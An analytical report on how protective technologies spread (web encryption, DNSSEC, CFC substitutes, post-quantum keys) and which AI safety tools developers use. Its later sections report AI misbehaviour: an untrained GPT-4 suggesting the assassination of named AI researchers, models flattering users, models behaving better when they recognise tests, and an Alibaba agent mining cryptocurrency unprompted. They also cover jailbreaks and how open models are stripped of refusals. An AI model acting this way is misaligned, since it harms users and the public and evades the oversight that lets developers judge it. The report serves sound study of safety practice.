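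In *Short-Run Subsidies and Long-Run Adoption of New Health Products*, Dupas (2014) found that households that had received a free or very cheap bed net were more likely to buy another a year later, presumably because they had learned that it worked. One worry had been that people who got free nets would refuse to pay for them afterwards.

### Encrypted pages and signed names

When a web address begins with "https", the browser encrypts the connection and checks a certificate that identifies the website. This stops someone on the same network from reading or altering the page. Websites have been able to use https since the mid-1990s, but at the end of 2015 only about 40 percent of the pages Firefox users loaded were encrypted. Most site owners had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and remember to renew it.

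Free certificates removed the expense. Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for millions of websites, began giving them to its customers in 2014 (Cloudflare, 2026). Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, opened to the public in December 2015 and offered free certificates that software could install and renew automatically. By January 2019, it had issued certificates for 223 million domain names (Aas et al., *Let's Encrypt*, 2019).

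Browser makers then put pressure on the sites that hadn't switched. In 2017, Google's Chrome began to label unencrypted pages "not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. Customers began asking shops why their websites were unsafe, which gave even shops that had never worried about eavesdroppers a reason to switch.

By late 2019, about 80 percent of Firefox page loads were encrypted. TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports that nearly 99 percent of the requests that people made through Cloudflare's network in July 2026 were encrypted, although the share in China was only 87 percent. These figures measure traffic, so they reveal little about encryption on the many small websites that hardly anyone visits.

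These changes overlapped, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Edward Snowden's revelations about mass surveillance alarmed technology companies in 2013, Google started to rank encrypted sites slightly higher in 2014, and browsers limited a faster way of loading pages to encrypted connections. Free certificates probably mattered most for small sites that had found the old process too expensive or tiresome, and the warnings for businesses that could easily have afforded a certificate but hadn't bothered to get one.

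DNSSEC had fewer of these advantages. The domain name system (DNS) turns a name, such as a bank's web address, into the numerical address of a computer. An attacker who forges DNS's answer can send visitors to the wrong computer. DNSSEC adds a digital signature to the answer so that a network can detect a forgery.

The operators of the domain name system's central directory began signing it with DNSSEC in 2010. By the mid-2020s, owners had signed only about one in twenty names ending in .com, and only about a third of internet users were on networks that checked signatures. If those shares applied evenly to all traffic, DNSSEC would have protected less than 2 percent of lookups. Most of the potential adopters who were waiting in 2006 for others to go first were still waiting.

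A site owner gains little by signing a domain name with DNSSEC if two-thirds of visitors can't benefit, and a network gains little by checking signatures if most names have none. Visitors see no warning on an unsigned site, but a mistake in signing can block them from reaching it. In 2021, the messaging company Slack made an error while introducing DNSSEC and cut off some users for most of a day.

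DNSSEC has spread where somebody changed the incentives. The organisations that run the Dutch and Swedish domains gave a discount to sellers of domain names that signed their customers' names, and more than half of Dutch names are now signed. A seller can sign thousands of names at once, so the discount had to persuade only a few hundred companies. The US government ordered its agencies to sign their .gov names by the end of 2009. Many missed the deadline, and the owners of .com names did not follow the agencies' example.

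DNSSEC may not be badly underadopted, because web encryption already prevents much of the same harm. If an attacker forges the address of an encrypted site, the fake site still can't show a valid certificate, and the browser will warn the visitor. Many site owners may therefore be right not to risk an outage by adopting DNSSEC.

The slow uptake is also not evidence of a special bias against protection. IPv6, a newer addressing system whose main purpose is to supply more internet addresses, has the same coordination problem. It carried under 30 percent of requests on Cloudflare's network in the third quarter of 2026, a slightly smaller share than a year earlier, according to TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026).

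### Replacing CFCs

World production of CFCs fell from about a million tonnes a year in the late 1980s to almost none by 2010. The order of events matters because people sometimes say that good substitutes led to the Montreal Protocol, and sometimes that the treaty led to the substitutes.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974 | The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland propose that CFCs destroy ozone |
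| Later 1970s | Du Pont looks for substitutes, then largely stops around 1980 |
| March 1985 | The Vienna Convention commits countries to cooperate but sets no limits |
| May 1985 | British scientists report a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica |
| 1986 | Du Pont supports international limits |
| September 1987 | The Montreal Protocol requires rich countries to halve CFC use by about the end of the century |
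| March 1988 | An expert panel reports that ozone is thinning over populated regions; Du Pont promises to stop making CFCs |
| 1990 | Countries agree to end CFC use altogether and to help poorer ones pay for it |
| Early 1990s | The main substitutes go on sale in large quantities |
| 1996 and 2010 | Deadlines for rich and poorer countries to stop making CFCs |

Before the Montreal Protocol restricted CFCs, scientists had a plausible theory that they damaged the ozone layer, and chemists had identified possible substitutes. But nobody sold the most important substitutes on a large scale until after the treaty. Du Pont had found that they would cost considerably more than CFCs, so customers had no reason to buy them while CFCs were legal. The company lost interest in them around 1980, when new regulation began to look unlikely. The treaty created a market for the substitutes, much as an advance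 market commitment does for a vaccine.

Du Pont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue. CFCs were an old product that many firms could make, whereas the substitutes were difficult to produce and would sell at a higher price. A worldwide limit therefore suited Du Pont better than a ban in the United States alone, which would have let foreign competitors keep selling CFCs. The company does not seem to have acted only for profit, since it promised to stop production days after the expert panel reported, but it could afford to keep that promise.

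The treaty also barred members from trading CFCs with countries that hadn't joined, so a country that refused would lose access to most of the market. Each country would otherwise have preferred to let the others pay, but the trade ban gave even a selfish government a reason to join.

Some of the best evidence that the ban was necessary comes from an apparent violation. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, once used to make insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Other researchers traced a large part of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities cracked down. At least some manufacturers evidently still preferred CFC-11 three decades after the treaty, so substitutes alone had not been enough to end its use.

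Many of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 countries agreed to phase those down as well.

### Encryption for a computer that nobody has built

Much of the internet's security depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a useful amount of time. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve some of the most important ones. No such computer is known to exist. Post-quantum encryption uses different mathematics that is meant to be secure even against a quantum computer of that size.

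Adopting post-quantum encryption early helps protect data that must stay secret for many years. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026), citing the US standards agency NIST, describes a strategy called "harvest now, decrypt later", in which an adversary records encrypted data today and waits for a computer that can decrypt it. A medical record or diplomatic cable that must stay secret for twenty years is already at risk if such a computer arrives in ten.

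Shor's result also made the danger easier to take seriously. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, notes that when Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they explained which materials could sustain a reaction and how it would lead to an explosion, rather than offering only an intuition. Cryptographers could likewise say exactly which codes would fail and why, and disagreed mainly about when.

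To start an encrypted connection, a browser and a website agree on a secret key, and both must support the new method of doing so. Cloudflare switched the method on for all its customers' websites in 2022, but it found that browsers supported it in under 3 percent of connections at the start of 2024. The share then rose quickly.

| Date | Share of human traffic to Cloudflare with post-quantum keys |
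|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | Under 3% |
| Late October 2025 | Over 50% |
| February 2026 | Over 60% |
| April 2026 | Over 65% |
| December 2026 | 73% |

The October figure comes from Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) and the latest one from GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). If the rise follows the S-shaped curve that Greene and colleagues fitted to other technologies, and is heading for 100 percent, it will take about three years to go from 10 to 90 percent, compared with a median of 27.5 years for those technologies.

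heise online's *Cloudflare Report* attributes the growth to browser updates. The timing supports this, because the websites had been ready for more than a year while almost nothing happened, and use took off when Chrome and then other browsers turned the method on by default. Most users never made a decision, and because browsers update themselves, most didn't have to install anything either.

The method also adds only about two kilobytes to the start of a connection, and it is safe to try. The version that Cloudflare tracks combines an established method with a new one called ML-KEM. An attacker would have to break both, so the connection is no less secure than before even if ML-KEM fails.

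The 73 percent figure excludes bots. With them included, the share was 57 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 32 percent a year earlier. The 73 percent figure also covers only the connection between the user and Cloudflare, which often has to fetch the page from the website's own server over a second connection. The certificates that prove a website's identity still use the older mathematics. Replacing them was less urgent, since nobody can use a future computer to impersonate a website today, but it is also harder, because the new signatures are much larger and many more organisations have to change their systems.

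Official deadlines mostly concern these harder parts. An executive order of June 2026 requires the US government's most important civilian systems to use post-quantum methods for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031, according to *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*. The previous federal target was 2035. Under separate rules, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

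### Four days in December

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (2026) told the owners of national security systems to speed up the change immediately. It said leading AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. It was especially concerned about the built-in code that devices use to check their own software, because that code may be impossible to update after purchase. An agency that buys the wrong device now might have to replace it later, just as a car sold without stability control may stay on the road for decades.

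Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's call the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). The next day, Cloudflare (2026) brought its deadline for completing the transition forward from 2029 to 2027, saying that AI-accelerated research had made the switch more urgent.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave more detail on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the public faced no immediate threat and NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected. Both companies had planned to finish switching their own systems several years from now, but brought the date forward to the first half of 2027.

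That same week, Anthropic also published research that slightly weakens the mathematics behind ML-KEM and a related signature standard, without breaking either in practice. Otto linked the NSA's announcement to this research, but Anthropic says that the announcement referred to the weaknesses described above and that these are unrelated to the research. The research is still a reason not to rely on any one method forever, and the NSA wants new equipment to have enough memory and processing power to accept a replacement.

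So far, the announcements have changed plans much more than systems. They can't explain the 73 percent, because nearly all of it was already in place. But they suggest that a credible private warning can shift a deadline by two years or more within days, at least among companies with the staff to act on it. Smaller organisations may find this harder. Rushing can also cause problems, as the outages that followed the autumn's hurried patching may have shown. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advised most users to take a "measured approach".

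### Which lever worked

The table compares the cases, with DNSSEC included as the one that lagged.

| Case | Who pays | Who benefits | How visible is the harm? | How many must act? | What worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | Car buyers | Mostly the wearer | Obvious, but rare for any one driver | Every driver, on every trip | Mandate, with enforcement |
| Bed nets | Donors and governments | The sleeper and the neighbours | Familiar and frequent | Millions of households, every night | Subsidy |
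| Web encryption | Sponsors of free certificates; site owners, in time | Visitors and site owners | Hidden until browsers showed warnings | A few browser makers, then millions of sites | Subsidy and default, with some bundling |
| DNSSEC | Domain owners and networks | Visitors and site owners | Almost invisible | Domain sellers or owners, and thousands of networks | Subsidy, in a few countries |
| CFC substitutes | Manufacturers and their customers | Everyone | Invisible until scientists measured it | Governments and a few dozen manufacturers | Mandate, with a commercial winner |
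| Post-quantum keys | Browser makers and network companies | People with long-lived secrets | No known harm yet | A few large companies | Default, bundled with browser updates |

These cases don't fit the prediction that people adopt protection more readily when they get most of the benefit. Most Americans ignored seat belts for years, even though belts protect the wearer. CFC substitutes replaced CFCs almost completely, and their benefit is shared by the whole planet. Visible harm doesn't explain adoption well either. Few children in rural Kenya had nets, although malaria was familiar there, and post-quantum keys reached most web traffic before any known attack.

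The number of people who have to make a decision better fits how quickly these technologies spread. Browser makers could turn on post-quantum keys for more than a billion people, and a few dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs. Every driver had to decide whether to wear a seat belt on every trip, and seat belts took the longest to spread. Families didn't have to pay for free nets but still had to hang them, so these are a partial exception.

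In all five successes, a workable product already existed at the time of the intervention, or was close enough that a guaranteed market could get it finished. The opponents could also accept the change. Carmakers preferred belt laws to airbags, and Du Pont could sell the substitutes. Where no such interest existed, someone else paid, as donors did for nets and sponsors did for certificates.

| Case | Change | Time taken |
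|---|---|---|
| Seat belts, United States | 14% to 90% of drivers | 32 years |
| Seat belts, Britain | About 40% to over 90% of drivers | Weeks |
| Bed nets, rural Kenya | 7% to 67% of young children | 2 years |
| Web encryption | About 40% to 80% of Firefox page loads | 4 years |
| CFCs | About 1 million tonnes a year to almost none | About 23 years from the treaty |
| Post-quantum keys | Under 3% to 73% of human traffic to Cloudflare | Almost 3 years |

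These times start when the lever was applied, which makes progress look faster than it was. American cars had belts for 17 years before the first state law, and websites could encrypt their pages for 20 years before most did. The two rows for seat belts also show how much the details of a law matter. Britain passed one national law that the police could enforce directly, while the United States passed dozens of state laws, many of them weak.

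### The same levers, failing

All five cases are here because the technology spread, so they can't show how often these measures fail. If governments had tried mandates for 50 protective technologies and succeeded with five, an account of those five would read much like this one.

Mandates, defaults and treaties have also failed. The device that stopped a car from starting until the seat belts were fastened was both a mandate and a default, but the requirement lasted only about a year. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on greenhouse gases, as the Montreal Protocol had on CFCs, but global emissions kept rising. Fossil fuels were far more important to the world economy than CFCs had been, the alternatives were expensive, and the treaty did little to penalise countries that stayed out.

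A subsidy can fail even when people accept the product. In *Up in Smoke*, Rema Hanna, Esther Duflo and Michael Greenstone (2016) studied a programme in the Indian state of Odisha that supplied cleaner cooking stoves at very low prices. Smoke from indoor cooking is a serious cause of lung disease, and the stoves produced much less of it in laboratory tests. Many households took one, but unlike a bed net, which only has to be hung up, a stove has to suit the cook at every meal, and these stoves also needed regular cleaning and repair. Families used them less and less, and the researchers found no lasting improvement in health.

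## Which AI safety tools are in use today?

AI safety tools, like the stoves in Odisha, can be in place and still do little good. A company may announce a safeguard it hasn't installed, or install one that doesn't work, and outsiders often can't tell because no independent party has checked. An adoption figure therefore means little unless we know whether it counts safeguards that are announced, installed, or working.

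The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the widest comparison of developers, using public documents and survey answers collected up to 3 June 2026. It covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and France's Mistral. The institute grades companies partly on whether they endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence for now, so its tables of company practices are more useful than its grades. The tables still depend on what companies disclose, and the institute acknowledges that it can't verify their claims.

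### Training that also improves the product

After its initial training, a language model only continues text. If someone asks it for a soup recipe, it may reply with a list of similar questions, because a page containing that request might continue that way. Developers fix this with human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

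Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times its size without this training. For the largest model, the extra training used less than 2 percent as much computing as the original training, and OpenAI also paid about 40 contractors. The same year, Anthropic introduced a variant in which the model criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles, and an AI system does much of the comparing that people would otherwise do.

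Some mixture of these methods is now standard among chatbot developers. This can be established without an audit, because customers would quickly notice if a chatbot hadn't learned to follow instructions. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) argues that companies already have a strong reason to pay for such work, because it makes their models more useful, and that they are more likely to neglect work that only reduces risk.

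The same method protects other people only if the developer trains for that too. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible before training it to refuse harmful requests. Guest and colleagues cite a tester who used the model between these two stages and posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress. The model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. This version was already good at satisfying its user, though OpenAI had no known plan to release it.

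Universal use doesn't mean the training works as a protection, either. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their approval can learn to flatter. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute argued that some of the worst harms so far, including suicides linked to chatbots, may be cases of this training working too well.

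### Filters against dangerous requests

A filter against biological misuse is usually a separate model that reads the user's request, the main model's answer or both, and blocks the exchange if it looks dangerous. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all run filters of some kind in addition to their models' own training, and xAI described filters for biological and chemical weapons in its 2025 documentation.

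Anthropic has published its own measurements of two versions of its filters. The version it described in early 2025 added about 24 percent to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A redesign it described a year later added about 1 percent and refused roughly 0.05 percent of traffic. Nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless, so most of those refusals are presumably mistakes.

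A filter that refuses an average of 0.05 percent of requests can still be a serious nuisance to a few customers, though most would never notice it. Out of 10 million requests, it would refuse 5,000. If biologists sent 10,000 of the 10 million and received half of the refusals, the filter would block a quarter of their requests.

Dangerous questions can still get through after a developer installs a filter. The Future of Life Institute reproduces May 2026 results from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit that put difficult virology questions to eight developers' models. Lower scores are better, so the scores appear to be the share of questions that each model answered instead of refusing.

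| Developer | Model | Virology questions apparently answered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 | 42% |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 | 44% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 84% |
| Z.ai | GLM 5.1 | 98% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5% |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen 3.6 Max | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 100% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large | 100% |

The spread in these figures is much too wide to be chance, and it shows that companies which all say they guard against biological misuse differ widely in which requests they block. A high figure doesn't prove that a developer has no filter, because honest virologists ask questions like these, and the company may have decided to block only requests that come closer to building a weapon.

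Some outsiders test the filters. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new "universal jailbreak", a way of wording requests that reliably gets past its filters. In spring 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to get GPT-5.5 to answer all five of a set of forbidden biology questions. Both companies make participants sign confidentiality agreements, so the public learns little about how well the filters worked. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has also examined prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards and seen unpublished details of their design. xAI's reward scheme doesn't cover the behaviour of its models, and the Future of Life Institute found no public scheme at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

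Filters against cyberattacks are harder to design because defenders need the same knowledge as attackers. A request to find the flaws in a web server could come from the server's owner or an attacker. Anthropic dealt with this in Project Glasswing by choosing which organisations could use Mythos Preview, instead of relying on a filter to judge each request.

Anyone who downloads a model can avoid these safeguards. The filter runs on the developer's computers, so people who run the model on their own machines can leave it out. They can also train the model further until it stops refusing. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have released their leading models for download without safeguards that resist such tampering. OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba Cloud have released only less capable models in this way, according to the Future of Life Institute.

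Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is a partial remedy. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts relevant to biological weapons before training fairly small models. The removal took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training and didn't noticeably reduce the models' general abilities. After 10,000 steps of further training on biological texts, the models still hadn't recovered most of the missing knowledge. However, they could still use dangerous information that someone pasted into a request.

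### Marks on AI-generated images

Watermarking also protects mainly outsiders, here people who might mistake a fake picture for a real one. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 popular image generators, found mostly through Google, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They had each generator make at least two images, including a deepfake, usually of Donald Trump at McDonald's. Then they searched the files, the code and the companies' documentation for signs that the images were marked.

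The paper reports that 19 of the 50 generators, or 38 percent, used some machine-readable mark. That count is right, but it includes five generators that marked only some of their images. Excluding those leaves 14, or 28 percent. The table breaks down the results.

| Type of generator | Tested | Any machine-readable mark | Consistent mark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs on the company's own model | 10 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
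| Runs on another company's model, and names it | 15 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Own-brand app that doesn't name its model | 15 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| All | 50 | 19 | 14 | 9 |

Many of the marks are also easy to remove. Twelve generators wrote a note in the image's metadata, the information stored alongside the picture. Anyone can delete it, and social media sites often remove it automatically. Eight generators put an invisible watermark in the picture itself, which is usually harder to remove, but only three of them did so consistently.

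The audit gives a little-known app the same weight as ChatGPT. The best-known companies mostly mark their images, so the share of all AI images that carry a mark may be well above 38 percent. Rijsbosch and colleagues may also have missed marks that companies keep secret, and they may have lost some metadata when they saved images from sites with no download button.

Visible labels were rarer, although adding a line of text to a picture takes almost no effort. Nine generators had them, but five of those let users remove the label, in several cases by paying, so only four (8 percent) always applied one. Unlike an invisible mark, a label makes the picture less attractive to the customer. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that large companies also have their own reasons to use invisible marks, such as keeping AI-generated pictures out of the training data for their next models.

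Customers' preferences may also explain why so little AI-generated text carries a watermark. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind marks text by slightly changing which words its model picks, but gives only approved journalists, researchers and others access to the detector. OpenAI developed a method but hasn't adopted it, saying that people could get round the watermark and that it could stigmatise non-native English speakers. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that nearly a third of the users OpenAI surveyed said a watermark would put them off if rival products had none.

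In China, a national standard has required labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video since 2025. The Future of Life Institute lists the three Chinese developers as using watermarks, but it cites the legal requirement and the government's enforcement of it rather than tests of what their systems produce. It found no watermarks at xAI or Mistral, but Rijsbosch and colleagues had found metadata on images from both. The two studies may count different things.

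The European Union's AI Act similarly requires companies that provide image generators to put machine-readable marks on their output. Companies that use the generators to make deepfakes must disclose it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The Act set August 2026 as the start date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027, and the European Parliament favoured a shorter delay. An unmarked image from autumn 2026 is therefore not clear proof of a breach.

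The audit took place more than a year before the duty was due to begin, so it can't show whether the law works. But it provides a baseline, and repeating the audit would be easy because Rijsbosch and colleagues have published their detection software. Enforcement may be difficult because only three of the 40 generators outside Hugging Face came from companies based in the EU.

### Outside tests before release

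The table shows what the nine developers had disclosed about their safety plans and outside testing by June 2026, based on the Future of Life Institute's evidence.

| Developer | Published a safety framework? | How far the company says it has carried it out | Outside tests of its leading model before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Fully | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Substantially | Yes |
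| Meta | Yes | Substantially | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | In progress | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Didn't answer | Not specified |
| Z.ai | No | – | None commissioned |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral | No | – | None mentioned |

Four developers name the outsiders who tested their models. OpenAI had several organisations test GPT-5.5, including the British and US governments' AI institutes. It gave testers access for up to three weeks and let them use versions that don't refuse dangerous requests. Testing those versions shows what the model can do if somebody gets past its safeguards.

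These testers are not fully independent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay them, though both say payment never depends on the result. Testers need OpenAI's permission to publish what they found before release. OpenAI also told the institute that outside testers finished only after many of its staff had begun using the model. Such tests can protect the public, but they come too late to prevent harm a model might do inside the company. Meta said its tests were complete before broad internal use.

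Tests may also have become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected.

None of the nine developers mentioned any independent review of its own evaluations for the model that the institute graded. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, but the auditor will check whether a company has complied with the law, which isn't quite the same as checking whether its evaluations were any good.

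### What METR found

The closest thing to such a check is the work of METR, a US non-profit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this. METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with the review, so the review seems to have had some effect.

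In October 2026, METR reviewed a different part of a later Anthropic report, which argued that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against Anthropic's intentions. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

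METR's independent review also included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. These led METR to think that the monitoring Anthropic already used on its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic at least let METR see the examples and publish criticism. Other companies' monitoring might look better or worse under the same scrutiny, but there is little comparable evidence.

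This sort of review seems to be spreading. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study, which METR began in February 2026, of the risks from AI agents working inside those companies. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, for example by writing and running code. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives the results.

Some companies also watch their agents as they work. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that one of its most capable models reviews what its standard internal coding agents do and alerts staff to suspicious behaviour. This is more expensive than using a simple filter, but the company itself is one of the likely victims if an agent misbehaves. At Alibaba, an experimental agent began using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency without instructions, and an ordinary firewall flagged the odd traffic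 before the researchers noticed it.

### Published safety frameworks

A safety framework is a document that states which dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what it will do if a model has them. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with one, more than double the number at the start of the year. This is fast growth for a protective measure, but the count measures announcements, and a framework costs little to write. Following one becomes expensive if it means delaying a profitable model.

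The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped commitments in their safety frameworks to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic, for example, now commits only to considering a pause, depending partly on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets the company's leaders overrule its safety advisers. Few of the frameworks give numerical thresholds, so outsiders can't easily tell when a company has broken its own rules.

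Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it. That seems fair about pauses, but the newest frameworks are broader in other ways. Google DeepMind's, for example, now covers attempts to manipulate people, as well as models that act against their developers' wishes. Counting frameworks would have missed both the additions and the retreats.

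### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity, hoping to catch problems that don't show in its answers. Anthropic used this approach in its safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in September 2025. Its researchers found internal signals that seemed to represent the thought that a situation was a test. When they suppressed some of these signals, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Ordinary testing would have missed that the model's good results depended partly on its recognising the tests.

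Such checks before release are still unusual. They need specialist staff and full access to the model, so outsiders can rarely do them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind more often use a less demanding method, in which they read the reasoning a model writes down before it answers and test whether that reasoning stays legible. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute objected to treating interpretability as the main safety strategy, because "detection is not prevention". This is true of every tool that produces information, including smoke alarms, but it matters less if the developer is prepared to hold back a model when a tool detects a problem.

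### Companies that build on other people's models

Most organisations that use AI didn't develop it, and there is less evidence about what they do. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) finds that more of them are adopting policies on responsible use, but more slowly than AI itself is spreading. Having a policy also doesn't show that an organisation follows it. *Responsible AI* adds that nobody has settled whether the company that develops a system or the customer that buys it should be responsible for the harm it does.

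In a 2024 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 27 percent of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said that employees checked everything it produced before anyone used it, and a similar share said that they checked a fifth or less. Checking takes staff time, but it mostly protects the company from its own mistakes, so the benefit is largely private. Practice still varied widely, and some of that variation is sensible, since a draft of an internal email needs less checking than advice to a patient.

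Products built on another company's model often lack the protections that the model's developer uses. In the watermarking audit, 8 of the 10 companies with their own models marked their images, compared with 11 of the other 40 generators. Many of those 40 used models from Stability AI and Black Forest Labs. Both developers offer a watermark, but images from the apps built on their models often lacked it.

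*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, found a similar gap for agents. They examined 30 prominent agents, many of which run on models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. For 25 of them, the company had disclosed no results from its own safety tests, and for 23 they found no information about outside testing. Some companies may run tests without publishing the results, so these figures measure disclosure rather than safety. But like buyers of secure software, a customer choosing between two agents would usually have no information about which is safer.

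### What share of research goes to safety?

In the most careful count, Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that about 2 percent of AI research articles published between 2017 and 2022 concerned safety, defined broadly to include general work on making AI systems reliable. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others put the share at 1 to 3 percent in the journal *Science* in 2024, and urged companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Papers are a poor guide to effort inside companies, which don't publish everything they do.

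Another measure is the number of people working on AI safety. Stephen McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people did so full time in 2025, roughly 600 of them in technical research. He counted mainly organisations and teams concerned with the most serious risks, so his estimate might leave out a programmer who maintains a chatbot's filters.

Companies reveal very little about their safety work. The Future of Life Institute asked developers how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Z.ai answered "10+" and said these staff dealt with immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta listed their teams without giving numbers.

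Even with full disclosure, the share of researchers working on safety would depend on how safety is defined. A company with 1,000 researchers might have 30 who study catastrophic risks, 70 who build filters and 150 who train models on human feedback. Safety's share would be 3 percent if only the first group counted, 10 percent if the filter builders were included and 25 percent if all three groups were. A company that wants to look responsible could truthfully cite 25 percent, and a critic could truthfully cite 3 percent.

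Promises are an even less reliable guide than definitions to the resources going into AI safety. In 2023, OpenAI said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Fortune reported a year later that the team had never received anything close to that, and by then OpenAI had disbanded it. In March 2026, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year, with "AI resilience" as one of its main areas. Part of the money is for health, so the amount for safety is unclear. AI developers have meanwhile announced investments of hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres, although that money pays for buildings and chips as well as research.

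### Does use follow private benefit?

Economic theory predicts that companies will use safety tools most when they improve the product, less when they mainly protect outsiders, and least when they produce information that anyone can use. The first part of this prediction holds. Training on human feedback is close to universal, while at least four of the nine leading developers run filters against biological weapons and 14 of 50 image generators consistently mark their output. Companies also mostly use watermarks that customers can't see, which fits the theory.

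On paper, about as many developers use tools that produce information as run biological filters. Five of the nine developers have published safety frameworks, and four have outsiders test their models. But the quality of the information is weaker, because outside tests last a few weeks, companies control much of what testers can publish, and independent reviews such as METR's are rare.

Biological filters are the clearest exception to the theory. They do little for honest customers, and until recently they added noticeably to the cost of running a model. Several leading developers installed them anyway, before any known attack and mostly before any law required it.

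## Will AI safety tools follow the same pattern?

People disagree about whether the spread of biological filters is an exception to the underadoption of protective technologies. Some expect AI safety tools to be neglected like levees and patches, some expect them to spread easily, and others expect only the commercially useful ones to spread.

### Why a race might squeeze out safety

Pessimists point to conditions that slowed the adoption of other protective technologies. The worst harms from AI would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. These harms would be rare, so a developer could skip a safeguard for years without anything going wrong, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it had been careful or lucky. Unlike levee builders, AI developers also compete to be first.

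Competition matters because making an AI system safer usually means accepting some extra expense, delay or lost performance, known as the safety tax. Examples include the computing power that a filter uses, three weeks of outside testing, or a refusal to answer a biologist's legitimate question. The tax can also be negative. Training on human feedback made OpenAI's early models slightly worse at some standard tests, but people liked the models so much better that developers would have wanted to use it regardless of safety.

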